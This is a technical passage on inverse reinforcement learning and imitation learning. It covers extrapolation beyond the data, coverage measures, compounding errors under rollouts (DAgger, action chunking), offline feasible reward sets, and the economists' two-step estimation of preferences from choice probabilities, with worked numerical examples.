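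An observer that restricts its queries to the range of the observed data can still extrapolate the reward beyond it. Suppose the observer knows the controller perfectly between −0.3 and 0.3 and queries nowhere else. If it fits $q=w\,x^2$ to those queries, the formula gives a cost of about 3.8 at $x=2$. If it adds an $x^4$ feature, the cost there is about −6. The observer should therefore claim to know the cost only within the range it queried. The same caution applies to the two-stage method of *Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems*, which compares the learner's controller with the demonstrator's only at recorded states but returns a cost formula that extends beyond them.

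#### Measuring coverage

In machine learning, *covariate shift* is a mismatch between the states in the data and the states where the fit is used. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) studies demonstrations whose states do not follow the expert's long-run distribution, for example because someone picked the states and then labelled them with expert actions. Reweighting the recorded state-action pairs can compensate for uneven data, but it cannot supply an action at $x=2$ if the data contain no states near it.

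A *coverage coefficient* measures how far accuracy on the data limits the error elsewhere. *OPRIDE* (2026), which concerns learning from recorded preferences, uses a coefficient of this kind for errors in value functions and warns that extrapolation errors can be large without an assumption about coverage. One can define a similar number for a controller queried at $x_q$:

$$C(x_q) = \max_f \frac{f(x_q)^2}{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{data}} f(x)^2},$$

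where $f$ is the difference between any two controllers of the assumed form. If the true controller has that form, the squared error at the query is at most $C$ times the mean squared error on the data. For recorded states spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3, $C(2)$ is 133 for lines through the origin and about 3.7 million for cubics with terms in $x$ and $x^3$. The observer is less likely to be wrong in assuming a cubic, but the data then provide almost no limit on its action at $x=2$.

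#### Weighting queries by uncertainty

An *ensemble* is a set of controllers fitted to resampled versions of the data, and the spread of their outputs serves as a measure of uncertainty. This measure works only if the controllers are flexible enough to differ away from the data. Suppose the data contain 100 state-action pairs with random errors of 0.01 in the actions. At $x=2$, an ensemble of lines would give about −1.965 with a standard deviation of 0.012, although the true action is more than 80 standard deviations away. An ensemble of cubics would give about +0.56 with a standard deviation of 1.9, a spread wide enough to include the true action.

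The observer can weight each query by the inverse of the variance of its inferred cost. With cubics, a query at $x=2$ gets about ten million times less weight than one at $x=0.3$, which far more than offsets the distant query's 2,000-fold greater influence on the fit. With lines, the weighting only cancels that influence, so the wrong cost at $x=2$ counts as much as the nearly correct one at $x=0.3$. Where the weighting works, it also removes most of the excitation that the distant query would have supplied.

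A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. Its *length scale* sets the distance over which the action at one state is informative about the action at another. With a length scale of 0.5 and a prior mean of zero, the estimate at $x=2$ depends almost entirely on the prior. Uncertainty therefore grows with distance from the data, and the observer doesn't have to assume a line or a cubic, but does have to assume that the length scale is right. A much longer length scale would extend the trend near $x=0$ to $x=2$ with unwarranted confidence.

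If the observer could still reach the demonstrator, it should instead query them in states where its uncertainty is high. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews methods that query a real expert for actions when the current distribution over rewards leaves the expert's choice ambiguous. It points out that the choice may be ambiguous just because several actions are equally good.

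#### Reporting a distribution over rewards

The observer can also sample many controllers from the ensemble or the Gaussian process, infer a reward from each and report the distribution of rewards. It must sample whole controllers because errors at different states are correlated, like the errors in the two gains in the lane example. In the scalar problem, the expected cost at a state equals the square of the mean action plus the action's variance. For the cubics, the inferred cost at $x=2$ has a mean of about 4.1 and a standard deviation of 5.7, so users can see that the reward is practically unknown there.

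The distribution still depends on its assumptions. For the Gaussian process, the expected cost at $x=2$ is about 1 if the prior standard deviation of the action is 1, and about 4 if it is 2. The value of 1 is close to the true 0.93 only by luck. The distribution also leaves out the ambiguity between rewards that produce the same controller, unless the observer adds it separately.

#### Testing on held-out demonstrations

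If the observer holds out a random selection of recorded pairs, the line will pass the test, because the held-out states come from the same range as the rest. It is better to hold out the states at the edge of that range. A line fitted only to states up to 0.15 has an error of 0.3 per cent at $x=0.15$ and 2.5 per cent at $x=0.3$. This rapid growth suggests that the controller is nonlinear. But the discrepancy at $x=0.3$ is only 0.007, so with random errors of 0.01 the observer would have to average over several pairs to detect it.

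Such a test still covers only the recorded range. A held-out demonstration that starts at $x=2$ would expose the error. Checking that the inferred reward reproduces the fitted controller would miss it, because the fitted controller $u=-x$ is optimal for the inferred cost $x^2+u^2$.

### What a fixed record can determine

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli study what an observer can learn about the reward from a fixed dataset that covers only some states and actions. Their problems have finitely many states and last $H$ steps. The observer has trajectories from an expert, who always takes the same action at a given state and step, and from a second policy that may try other actions.

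The previous section defined the feasible set by requiring the expert to be optimal in every state. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the expert maximises the expected total reward from its usual starting states. An observer who only wants to know which rewards explain the observed behaviour therefore does not need to guess what the expert would do in states it never reaches. But to judge whether the expert chose well, the observer must still know where other actions would have led. If the data do not cover those actions, even unlimited data of the same kind cannot determine the feasible set.

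The paper therefore defines two sets that the observer can learn. The *sub-feasible* set contains the rewards that are compatible with the expert's behaviour under every transition model that agrees with the data. The *super-feasible* set contains the rewards that are compatible with it under at least one such model. The true feasible set lies between them. Suppose a driver always turns left at a junction, towards a village, and nobody has recorded where the right turn leads. A reward of 1 for reaching the village and 2 for reaching the city explains the left turn only if the right turn does not lead to the city. This reward is therefore in the super-feasible set but not in the sub-feasible set.

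Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms. IRLO computes both sets from the estimated transition probabilities. PIRLO also allows for errors in those probabilities by considering every transition model within a confidence region. With high probability, its smaller set contains only compatible rewards and its larger set contains all of them. The observer can use the two sets to classify a reward proposed by another method as compatible, incompatible or undecided at the chosen confidence level. Lazzati and colleagues applied this check to highway driving data.

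To reach an error of $\epsilon$, both algorithms need a number of trajectories from the second policy that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. PIRLO's guarantee adds a term proportional to

$$\frac{H^6}{\rho\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the smallest probability with which the second policy visits any state and action that the expert uses. The extra term is therefore largest when the second policy rarely does what the expert does. The number of expert trajectories does not depend on $\epsilon$, because a single visit to a state is enough to record the expert's action there.

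The result is much weaker when the observer has only the expert's trajectories, as in the lane example. Every reward in the sub-feasible set must then give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. Such a reward cannot represent a sacrifice made now for a later benefit, which, according to the paper, brings IRL close to behavioural cloning. The lane driver makes such a sacrifice by steering, which has a higher immediate cost than leaving the wheel alone but lowers later costs. Without a model of the vehicle, the driver's true cost would therefore be outside the set of rewards that the observer can be sure of.

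Knowing where an alternative action leads can remove this restriction. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the alternative leads somewhere different from the expert's action, some reward function in the sub-feasible set gives the alternative the higher immediate reward. The 2020 method gets this knowledge from the estimated dynamics, whose assumed form predicts motion under actions the demonstrator never took. A query far from the data therefore depends on both the controller and the dynamics being accurate at a state where the observer has tested neither.

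## When the controller is rolled out and errors grow over time

In the 2020 method of Self and colleagues, the observer picks each query state afresh, so a wrong action at one query does not affect which state it queries next. The method therefore avoids *compounding error*, in which each mistake along a rollout leads to states where the next mistake is more likely or larger. The estimated controller can still be wrong at any single state.

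An observer that rolls out the controller loses this protection, because each action determines the next query state. Many IRL methods in machine learning need rollouts because they compare whole trajectories instead of checking the optimality equations one state at a time. Economists simulate estimated decision rules forward for a similar purpose.

### Why the classical bound grows with the square of the horizon

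Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that ordinary supervised learning ignores a feature of imitation: the learner's actions determine which states it sees next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the resulting bound. A task lasts $T$ steps and costs between 0 and 1 per step. The learner's action differs from the expert's with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

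$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon .$$

The learner follows the expert's path until its first mistake, so the probability that it leaves the path within $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$. After that it may be in a state unlike any in the data, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum cost of 1 at every remaining step. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.1 and the cost after it is at most 100, so the expected extra cost is at most 10. If each mistake cost one unit and the learner then returned to the expert's path, that bound would be 0.1.

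The quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts a sequence, using its own last output as input. With the same error rate and length, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes. The formula fits a case in which one wrong output makes all later ones wrong until a second mistake cancels the first.

In many tasks, mistakes do less damage. Ross and colleagues also consider an expert who can recover from the learner's mistakes. Let $\kappa$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $\kappa T\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ measured in the states that the learner reaches. With $\kappa=5$ and the numbers above, this bound is 0.5. If even the expert cannot recover, $\kappa$ can be as large as $T$ and the improvement disappears.

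### Asking the expert where the learner goes

The second bound requires a low error rate in the states the learner itself reaches, and demonstrations alone do not provide data there. The standard remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In the first round, the expert performs the task and the learner fits a policy to the recorded actions. In later rounds, the learner performs the task and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken. The policy is then refitted to all the data collected so far. Ross and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions on the loss function and with unlimited trajectories in each round, a number of rounds roughly proportional to $\kappa T$ is enough to achieve the linear bound, apart from a constant.

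"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tests its method, DAgger, on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Each round added one lap of about 1,000 images, and a human supplied the correct joystick position for each image. After 15 rounds, or about 15,000 labels, the learned policy no longer fell off. A policy trained only on the expert's own laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few examples of recovery.

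In Super Mario Bros., the learner trained on demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and the data contained no examples of getting away. DAgger did much better, but it used 100,000 labels, 5,000 in each of 20 rounds. The labels came from a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and without it a person would have had to label all of those situations.

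Errors compounded much less in a handwriting task, where the learner used its guess for one letter to help recognise the next. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6 per cent accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5 per cent. The image of the current letter made up most of the input, so an earlier mistake changed only a small part of it.

DAgger therefore takes expert time and requires the learner to make its mistakes in the real system, which may be acceptable in a game but not on a road. It also needs an expert who answers questions, and the 2020 method is meant for observers who may not have one. If the observer ran DAgger with the estimated controller in place of the expert, every label would agree with the estimate, so the extra rounds would not correct any errors.

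### Whether the system damps or magnifies a deviation

The classical bound treats an action as either right or wrong. An estimated steering controller is slightly wrong almost everywhere, so the size of the resulting deviation is more informative. Take a system with one state variable, $x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t$, a demonstrator who uses $u=-kx$ and an estimate $\hat u=-\hat k x$. Let $e_t$ be the difference between the rollout and the path the demonstrator would have taken from the same start. Subtracting one path from the other gives

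$$e_{t+1} = (a-b\hat k)\,e_t + b\,(k-\hat k)\,x_t .$$

The first term is the old error multiplied by a factor that depends on both the system and the estimated controller. The second is the new error at each step, caused by the wrong action in the demonstrator's current state. If we write $\rho$ for the factor and treat the new error as a constant $d$, then $e_{t+1}=\rho e_t+d$. The table starts from $e_0=0$.

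| Factor $\rho$ | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5d | 9.9d | settles at 10d |
| 1.0 | 10d | 50d | grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 15.9d | 1,164d | grows exponentially |

A modest difference in the controller can move a system from the first row to the last. If a deviation grows by 20 per cent per step without control, a controller that reduces that growth rate by 30 percentage points gives $\rho=0.9$, while an estimate that reduces it by only 10 gives $\rho=1.1$.

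The lane vehicle belongs with the first row, because it returns to the centre even without steering. The worst gains in the earlier perturbation table have $k_1$ 20 per cent too high and $k_2$ 20 per cent too low. With these gains, the correct dynamics and a start one unit off centre, the rollout's offset never differs from the driver's by more than 0.05, and the difference dies out as the vehicle settles. Yet the same gains imply a slightly negative weight on sideways speed. A rollout can therefore look accurate from start to finish while the reward inferred from the same controller is badly wrong, because inferring the reward can amplify errors in the gains even when the rollout does not.

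### Why stability is not always enough with continuous actions

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a stable system does not always keep the learner's errors small. In the problems they construct, disturbances fade exponentially both when the system runs on its own and when the expert controls it. The dynamics and the expert's policy are smooth, and the learner sees $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each but does not know the dynamics.

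The theorem concerns *simple* policies, which are smooth, depend only on the current state and have the same random noise, if any, in every state. Some simple policy can match the expert on the demonstrated states with an error proportional to a quantity $\epsilon_n$ that shrinks as $n$ grows. But for any method that returns simple policies, there is a problem in the family on which the error in execution is at least

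$$C\min\left\{1.05^{H}\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply the policy changes and how sharply it bends. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200, although the second term caps the bound.

In a one-variable example, system A follows $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+u_t$ and its expert uses $u=-1.2x$. Control has the opposite effect in system B, which follows $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t-u_t$, so its expert uses $u=1.2x$. Each expert turns a deviation $x$ into $-0.7x$ at the next step, and without control the deviation halves. But A's expert in system B multiplies it by 1.7 per step. If the demonstrations never contain such a deviation, the learner cannot determine which system it is controlling. Applying no control would be safe here, but Simchowitz and colleagues construct their example so that doing so contradicts the recorded actions. Any simple policy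 the learner chooses then makes one of the two possible systems unstable.

The bound applies to any method that learns from the data without interacting further with the system and returns a simple policy, including an IRL method that returns the optimal policy for the reward it infers. The bound relies on the dynamics being unknown. If they were known, the learner could consider only policies that stabilise the system and so avoid compounding errors, though this might take a lot of computation. An observer that has learned the dynamics well can also check that a policy stabilises the system before rolling it out. While its model is uncertain, it would have to check the policy against every model consistent with the data.

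In a simulation of one of these difficult systems, behavioural cloning with a squared-error loss accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which draws actions from a learned distribution that can have several peaks, did better. Applying no control produced larger errors at first but eventually smaller ones than every learned policy, because the system was stable on its own and nothing interfered with it.

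#### Why discrete actions can be different

Simchowitz and colleagues contrast their theorem with a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra, in which a longer horizon may not make imitation harder if the learner maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions, as language models do with words. The 2024 analysis measures the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories. For a deterministic expert, this distance is closely related to the probability that the learner picks exactly the expert's action.

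A learner can often agree exactly with high probability when there are only a few possible actions, but generally not when actions are continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most 1. From $n$ exact samples, a learner can estimate such a function with an error of order $1/n$, but in the worst case the expected rate at which the estimate fails to match the function exactly is still 100 per cent. The bounds on the feasible reward set had the same weakness. Rounding actions to a grid would make exact agreement possible, but the rounding error could then compound.

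#### Executing several actions without feedback

The theorem does not cover policies that are not simple. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses *action chunking*, in which the policy observes the state once, plans several actions and executes them without observing the state again.

Systems A and B show why this can help. Suppose the learner is in system B but uses a model of A and A's expert policy. With feedback at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.7 per step. With chunks of three, the learner plans the actions $-1.2x$, $0.84x$ and $-0.588x$, which would be right in A. In B, they take the deviation from $x$ to $1.7x$, then to $0.01x$ and then to $0.593x$. The deviation shrinks by about 40 per cent per chunk, even though the model and the policy are both wrong, because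 the later actions do not respond to the mistake and it decays through the system's own stability.

Zhang and colleagues prove that with sufficiently long chunks, the error along the whole trajectory is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The learner has to execute the chunk, because planning several actions but replanning after the first does not help. In a simulated robot task with 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate considerably.

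Chunking helps only when the learner acts in a real system that differs from its model. When an observer rolls out the estimated controller in its own model, the plan and the simulation use the same dynamics. The simulated vehicle therefore follows the same path with or without chunks.

#### Demonstrations with added noise

Chunking also fails if the system is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for such systems, no method that has only ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. They also show that plain behavioural cloning can work if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the states.

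Zhang and colleagues add noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations. The noise pushes the system off its path, and they record the action the expert intended, without the noise, so the data show how the expert corrects small deviations. They leave other demonstrations free of noise because, in a nonlinear system, the noisy paths drift away from the clean one, and a policy fitted only to noisy paths can have an error that more data do not remove. On a simulated running robot, simple noise worked about as well as methods that collect data over several rounds, provided the noise was large enough. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse because the early policies produced poor rollouts.

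The noise moves the system mainly in the directions in which control errors would move it, so the learner gets data where errors could grow. It does not have to vary the state in every direction, as persistent excitation would require. An observer cannot add noise to somebody else's steering, but gusts of wind may have the same effect if the observer records both the steering and the motion. The states the gusts produce may still not be varied enough to determine every reward weight.

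### What a rollout does to the inferred reward

The reward equations of the 2020 method hold at every state, so they still apply when a rollout leaves the demonstrator's path. In the lane example, every pair along a rollout has the same gains as a pointwise query, and a regression on sufficiently varied pairs returns the same weights. But the simulated vehicle settles just as the real one did, so the rollout loses the variety that the queries were meant to provide.

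A controller with the wrong shape causes larger errors. The last section's cubic, $u=-x+x^3/3$, is an estimate of the true controller $-\tanh x$, but in a rollout from $x=2$ it pushes the state outwards. After 0.5 units of time, the rollout has reached 3.06, while the demonstrator would have moved back to 1.53. The cubic's inferred cost at 3.06 is 42, while the true cost there is 0.99. By 0.7 units of time, the simulated state has diverged to infinity. The controller stays the same throughout the rollout, but each wrong action moves the next query to a state where the controller's error is larger.

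#### Running the learner in the real environment

Many IRL methods learn a reward without first fitting a controller to the data. They alternate between choosing a reward under which the expert does better than the current learner and improving the learner for that reward by trial and error. Because the learner is trained on the states its own actions lead to, its loss can grow linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically. However, finding a good policy may take exponentially many trials. Earlier work reduced the number of trials by starting the learner from states in the expert's demonstrations, but this brought back the quadratic growth in loss.

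In *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning Without Compounding Errors*, Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues ask when a method can avoid both problems. They start with a negative result from earlier work by Jia and others. For a horizon $H$, some tasks have two actions per state and up to $2^H$ candidate policies, none of them the expert's. On these tasks, any algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy must make a number of queries on the order of the number of candidates. This holds even if the algorithm knows the true reward and can query how good any action would be under the expert's policy. With 30 steps and the largest set of candidates, that is about a billion queries. An IRL method has less information, so it cannot be efficient in general either.

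Their positive result needs an extra condition, called reward-agnostic policy completeness. The *advantage* $A_r^\pi(s,a)$ is the change in total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. With $\Pi$ the set of candidate policies and $\rho_E$ the distribution of the expert's states, the completeness error is

$$\epsilon_\Pi = \max_{\pi,r}\left(\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_E}\Bigl[\max_a A_r^\pi(s,a)\Bigr] - \max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_E,\,a\sim\pi'}\bigl[A_r^\pi(s,a)\bigr]\right).$$

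It compares picking the best action separately in every state with the best that a single candidate policy can do. The maximum over rewards is there because the algorithm may have to improve the learner for many wrong rewards before it finds a good one. With unlimited expert data, $n$ reward updates, $|R|$ candidate rewards that include the true one, and policy search accurate to $\epsilon$, the learner's loss is at most

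$$H^2\epsilon + H\epsilon_\Pi + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|R|}{n}} .$$

Espinosa Dice and colleagues describe the growth as linear when $\epsilon_\Pi$ is bounded by a constant and $\epsilon$ is about $1/H$. But the reward per step is at most 1, so no policy can lose more than $H$ in total, and the bound is informative only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ and $\epsilon$ are well below those values. For 100 steps, the bound would limit the loss to 3 with $\epsilon=0.0001$, $\epsilon_\Pi=0.01$, a million candidate rewards and about 138,000 updates.

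The guarantee is also limited to the learner's performance under the true reward. It does not establish whether any reward chosen along the way is close to the true one, which is what the observer in the lane example wants to know. It assumes that the learner can practise in the environment and restart from the expert's states.

#### Running the learner in a learned model

Without access to the environment, the learner has to practise in a model. Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, first estimate the transition probabilities $\hat P$ from recorded data. They then look for the reward parameters $\theta$ that make the expert's recorded actions most likely:

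$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Bigr],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that maximises, in the learned model,

$$\mathbb E_{\hat P}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\bigl(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+U(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The entropy $\mathcal H$ rewards randomness in the policy. The term $U$ penalizes model uncertainty, which is usually measured by how much several fitted models disagree.

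The expert's trajectories come from the real system and the learner's from the model, so errors in the model affect the learned reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the algorithm adjusts each weight according to the difference between the expert's and the simulated learner's discounted feature totals. If the model understates the effect of steering, the simulated driver returns to the lane too slowly, and the fit compensates with a larger penalty on being off centre. Pointwise queries do not remove this bias. In the lane formulas, understating the effect of steering by 10 per cent raises the weight on offset from 1 to 1.10. With rollouts, the policy search can also steer the simulated vehicle into regions where the model's errors make the policy look better than it is. The penalty $U$ is meant to discourage this.

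The algorithm maximises a tractable substitute $\hat L$ for the true objective $L$. Zeng and colleagues bound the difference by

$$|L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta)| \le \frac{\gamma\,C_v}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_E}\,\bigl\|P(\cdot|s,a)-\hat P(\cdot|s,a)\bigr\|_1 ,$$

where $d_E$ is the distribution of the states and actions that the expert visits, and $C_v$ bounds the value function. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 19 for a discount factor of 0.95 and 99 for 0.99. For the same accuracy and the same $C_v$, the second case needs about 27 times as many recorded transitions. The value function itself can grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so in the worst case the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, much like the bound for imitation.

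The model has to be accurate only where the expert goes, which is a much weaker data requirement than covering every state and action. But the guarantee only bounds how far the likelihood of the expert's behaviour under the fitted reward falls below its likelihood under the best available reward. Two rewards can explain the behaviour equally well and still differ, for example by potential shaping.

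The policy depends only on the sum $r_\theta+U$, so a reward function flexible enough to represent $-U$ could cancel the penalty $U$ completely. The reported reward would then exceed the best fit without a penalty by the most where the model is least certain. The penalty can make the fit more cautious only to the extent that the form of the reward or the fitting algorithm prevents this cancellation.

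Zeng and colleagues report better results than earlier offline methods on simulated robot tasks, especially with few demonstrations. They also reused the inferred rewards with other data sets. This tests more than imitation of the original behaviour, but it does not test whether the weights are accurate.

### Refitting the controller to its own output

Errors can also grow over rounds of training if an observer adds synthetic pairs to the controller's data, refits the controller, and uses the new version to generate the next pairs. The 2020 method avoids this by keeping queried pairs out of the controller's history stack. A wrong action from a query can still distort the reward estimate until the next purge, but it doesn't affect the estimate of the demonstrator's controller.

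Mixing the recorded and synthetic pairs would do harm even without random noise. Refitting changes nothing at first, but when better state estimates later correct the recorded pairs, the old synthetic pairs keep the gain close to its earlier value. In a regression with a single gain, each pair is weighted by the square of its state. If the recorded states lie evenly between −1 and 1, and an equal number of queried states lie evenly between −5 and 5, the synthetic pairs have 25 times the total weight of the recorded ones. The refitted gain then moves only about 4 per cent of the way to the corrected value.

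If the synthetic actions contain random noise, for instance because the controller imitates a partly random demonstrator, each refit adds a new sampling error. Suppose the first fit has a standard error of 5 per cent, and each later fit uses only the latest synthetic data, with the same number of pairs, the same noise and the same spread of states. The variances add up, so after 15 more rounds the standard error is 20 per cent, which can be enough to make a reward weight negative in the lane example.

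Keeping the original record in every refit prevents this growth. If the recorded and synthetic pairs have equal influence, each round halves the deviation from the previous round and adds a new error, as in the recursion with $\rho=0.5$. The standard error then levels off at 5.8 per cent, slightly worse than the 5 per cent from the record alone, because the synthetic pairs add noise and no information.

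The estimated randomness can also change from round to round. Suppose the observer re-estimates the variance of the actions each round from 50 synthetic pairs, with one fitted gain and no original data. Each estimate is unbiased given the previous one, but the random errors multiply, and after 100 rounds the median estimate is only about 13 per cent of the original variance. Methods that infer the strength of a preference from how consistently the demonstrator acts on it would then infer a stronger preference, even though the demonstrator had not changed. With the reward $\lambda\log\pi$ from the identifiability results, the inferred penalty for departing from the usual action would be almost eight times too large in the median case.

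## The same two steps in economics

In the early 1990s, economists began to estimate a decision rule first and preferences second. They want the preferences because a rule fitted to past choices cannot forecast what people will do when prices or other constraints change. They split the estimation into two steps to save computing time. Their data usually cover many decision makers, so they were not trying to get more out of a single uninformative trajectory.

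### Avoiding a new solution for every candidate preference

The standard example comes from John Rust's 1987 study of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines. In a simplified version, a machine's age $s$ runs from 1 to 5. Each period, the manager either keeps the machine, at a maintenance cost of $\mu s$, or pays $R$ for a new one. The manager discounts future costs by a factor $\beta$ per period. Each option also carries a random gain or loss that the manager sees but the economist does not. Without these *shocks*, the model would predict the same action every time a machine reached a given age, and a single exception would refute it.

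Rust's method, the nested fixed point algorithm, starts with a guess for $\mu$ and $R$. It solves the manager's dynamic problem for that guess, compares the predicted choices with the recorded ones, changes the guess and repeats. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, observe that the computation required for these repeated solutions had deterred researchers from estimating any but the simplest models. Economists could use first-order conditions when choices were continuous, as the observer does in the lane example, but not when choices were discrete, because discrete choices satisfy only inequalities.

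### From choice probabilities to values

Let $v(a,s)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing optimally afterwards, leaving out the current shock. The agent takes the action with the largest sum of value and shock. Economists usually assume that the shocks are independent draws from a Type I extreme value distribution, which gives the logit formula

$$\Pr(a|s)=\frac{e^{v(a,s)}}{\sum_b e^{v(b,s)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\Pr(a|s)-\ln\Pr(b|s)=v(a,s)-v(b,s).$$

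The log ratio of two choice probabilities equals the difference between the values of the two choices. An economist can estimate the probabilities from recorded frequencies and obtain this difference without solving a dynamic problem. Hotz and Miller prove that choice probabilities also determine value differences for other known shock distributions. Similarly, in the control problem, the equation for the optimal control makes it possible to infer information about the value function from observed actions.

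The probabilities also supply the value of the future. Under the same assumption, the expected value of being in state $s$, before the shocks are known, is

$$V(s)=v(a,s)-\ln\Pr(a|s)+0.577$$

for any action $a$. Replacement always leads to a new machine, so its value is the same at every age. If $P(s)$ is the probability of replacement at age $s$, it follows that $V(s+1)-V(1)=\ln P(1)-\ln P(s+1)$. For a machine that has not reached the maximum age, the log ratio then becomes

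$$\ln\frac{1-P(s)}{P(s)} = R-\mu s+\beta\bigl[\ln P(1)-\ln P(s+1)\bigr].$$

If the economist assumes a value for $\beta$, only $R$ and $\mu$ are unknown. With $\mu=1$, $R=4$ and $\beta=0.9$, the manager replaces the machine with probabilities 0.123, 0.387 and 0.680 at ages 1, 2 and 3. Substituting these probabilities gives $R-\mu=3$ and $R-2\mu=2$, and solving these two equations recovers the true costs. A formula thus gives the manager's preferences from the estimated policy, as it gave the driver's weights from the gains.

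Hotz and Miller used a similar shortcut to study couples' contraceptive choices with data from the 1975 National Fertility Survey. Sterilisation ends the sequence of decisions, so valuing the other options requires only the next period's choice probabilities. The shortcut helps only with estimation. Hotz and Miller add that economists generally still have to solve the dynamic problem to predict behaviour under a new regime.

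#### Why rare choices cause trouble

The logarithm magnifies errors in probabilities near 0 or 1. If the probability that the manager keeps a machine rises from 0.98 to 0.99, the log odds rise by 0.70, from 3.89 to 4.60 (rounded). A rise from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.04. When the probability is 0.98, there is a 13 per cent chance that the alternative never occurs in 100 observations, in which case the estimated log odds are infinite.

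An error in the estimated replacement probabilities causes errors in the inferred preferences. Suppose the economist uses only the equations for ages 1 and 2 and estimates $P(1)$, the probability of replacing a new machine, as 1 per cent when it is 2 per cent. The inferred $\mu$ is then too high by 0.70 and the inferred $R$ by 2.03. The error in $R$ is larger because $P(1)$ is also used to calculate the value of the future.

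Even unbiased probability estimates can give biased estimates of preferences. If the true probability is 0.98, and half of all samples give an estimate of 0.97 and half give 0.99, the estimates are correct on average. But their log odds average 4.04, while the true log odds are 3.89. Economists can reduce the sampling error by smoothing the probabilities across similar states, as Hotz and Miller do with kernel methods. But smoothing adds its own error if behaviour differs between those states.

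### Simulating the estimated policy and altered versions of it

Solving the model repeatedly takes even more computation when several firms compete, because each firm's best policy depends on the others'. Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007), in *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, developed a two-step method that never computes an equilibrium. If the model has several equilibria but only one generated all the data, the economist doesn't have to guess which one the firms were in, because the first step estimates the policies they actually followed.

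In the first step, the economist estimates the firms' policies and the probabilities with which the state changes. For discrete choices, the economist uses the Hotz–Miller inversion. For a continuous choice such as investment, Bajari and colleagues assume that, in a given state, a firm's investment never falls as its private shock rises. A firm whose shock is at the 80th percentile then makes the 80th-percentile investment for its state, so the economist can recover the policy from the recorded distribution of investments.

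The second step values the policies by *forward simulation*. Hotz, Miller and colleagues had already used simulation with estimated choice probabilities in *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice* (1994). In Bajari and colleagues' version, the computer starts from some state, draws a shock for each firm, takes the actions the estimated policies prescribe and records the profits. It then draws the next state from the estimated probabilities and repeats until a firm leaves the market or discounting makes later profits negligible. The average over many paths estimates the value of the policy.

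If profits are linear in the unknown parameters $\theta$, this value is too, and for a policy $\sigma$ it equals $W(s;\sigma)\cdot\theta$. Because the vector $W$ does not depend on $\theta$, the computer needs to simulate each policy only once and can then multiply the same $W$ by any other $\theta$.

The economist next alters one firm's estimated policy, for example by adding a small random amount to its investment in each state, and simulates the altered policy against the same rivals. If the firm was behaving optimally, no altered policy can have a higher value. For each comparison $k$, let $g_k(\theta)$ be the value of the estimated policy minus the value of the altered one. The estimate of $\theta$ minimises the average squared violation,

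$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\min\{g_k(\theta),0\}\bigr)^2 .$$

A comparison in which the estimated policy does better contributes nothing.

#### Altered policies as worse alternatives

A control problem with one state variable shows what the comparisons can determine. Let $\dot x=u$, and let the demonstrator minimise the integral of $qx^2+u^2$ with a true weight of $q=1$. The optimal controller is $u=-x$. From a start at $x=1$, a controller $u=-kx$ costs

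$$\frac{q}{2k}+\frac{k}{2}.$$

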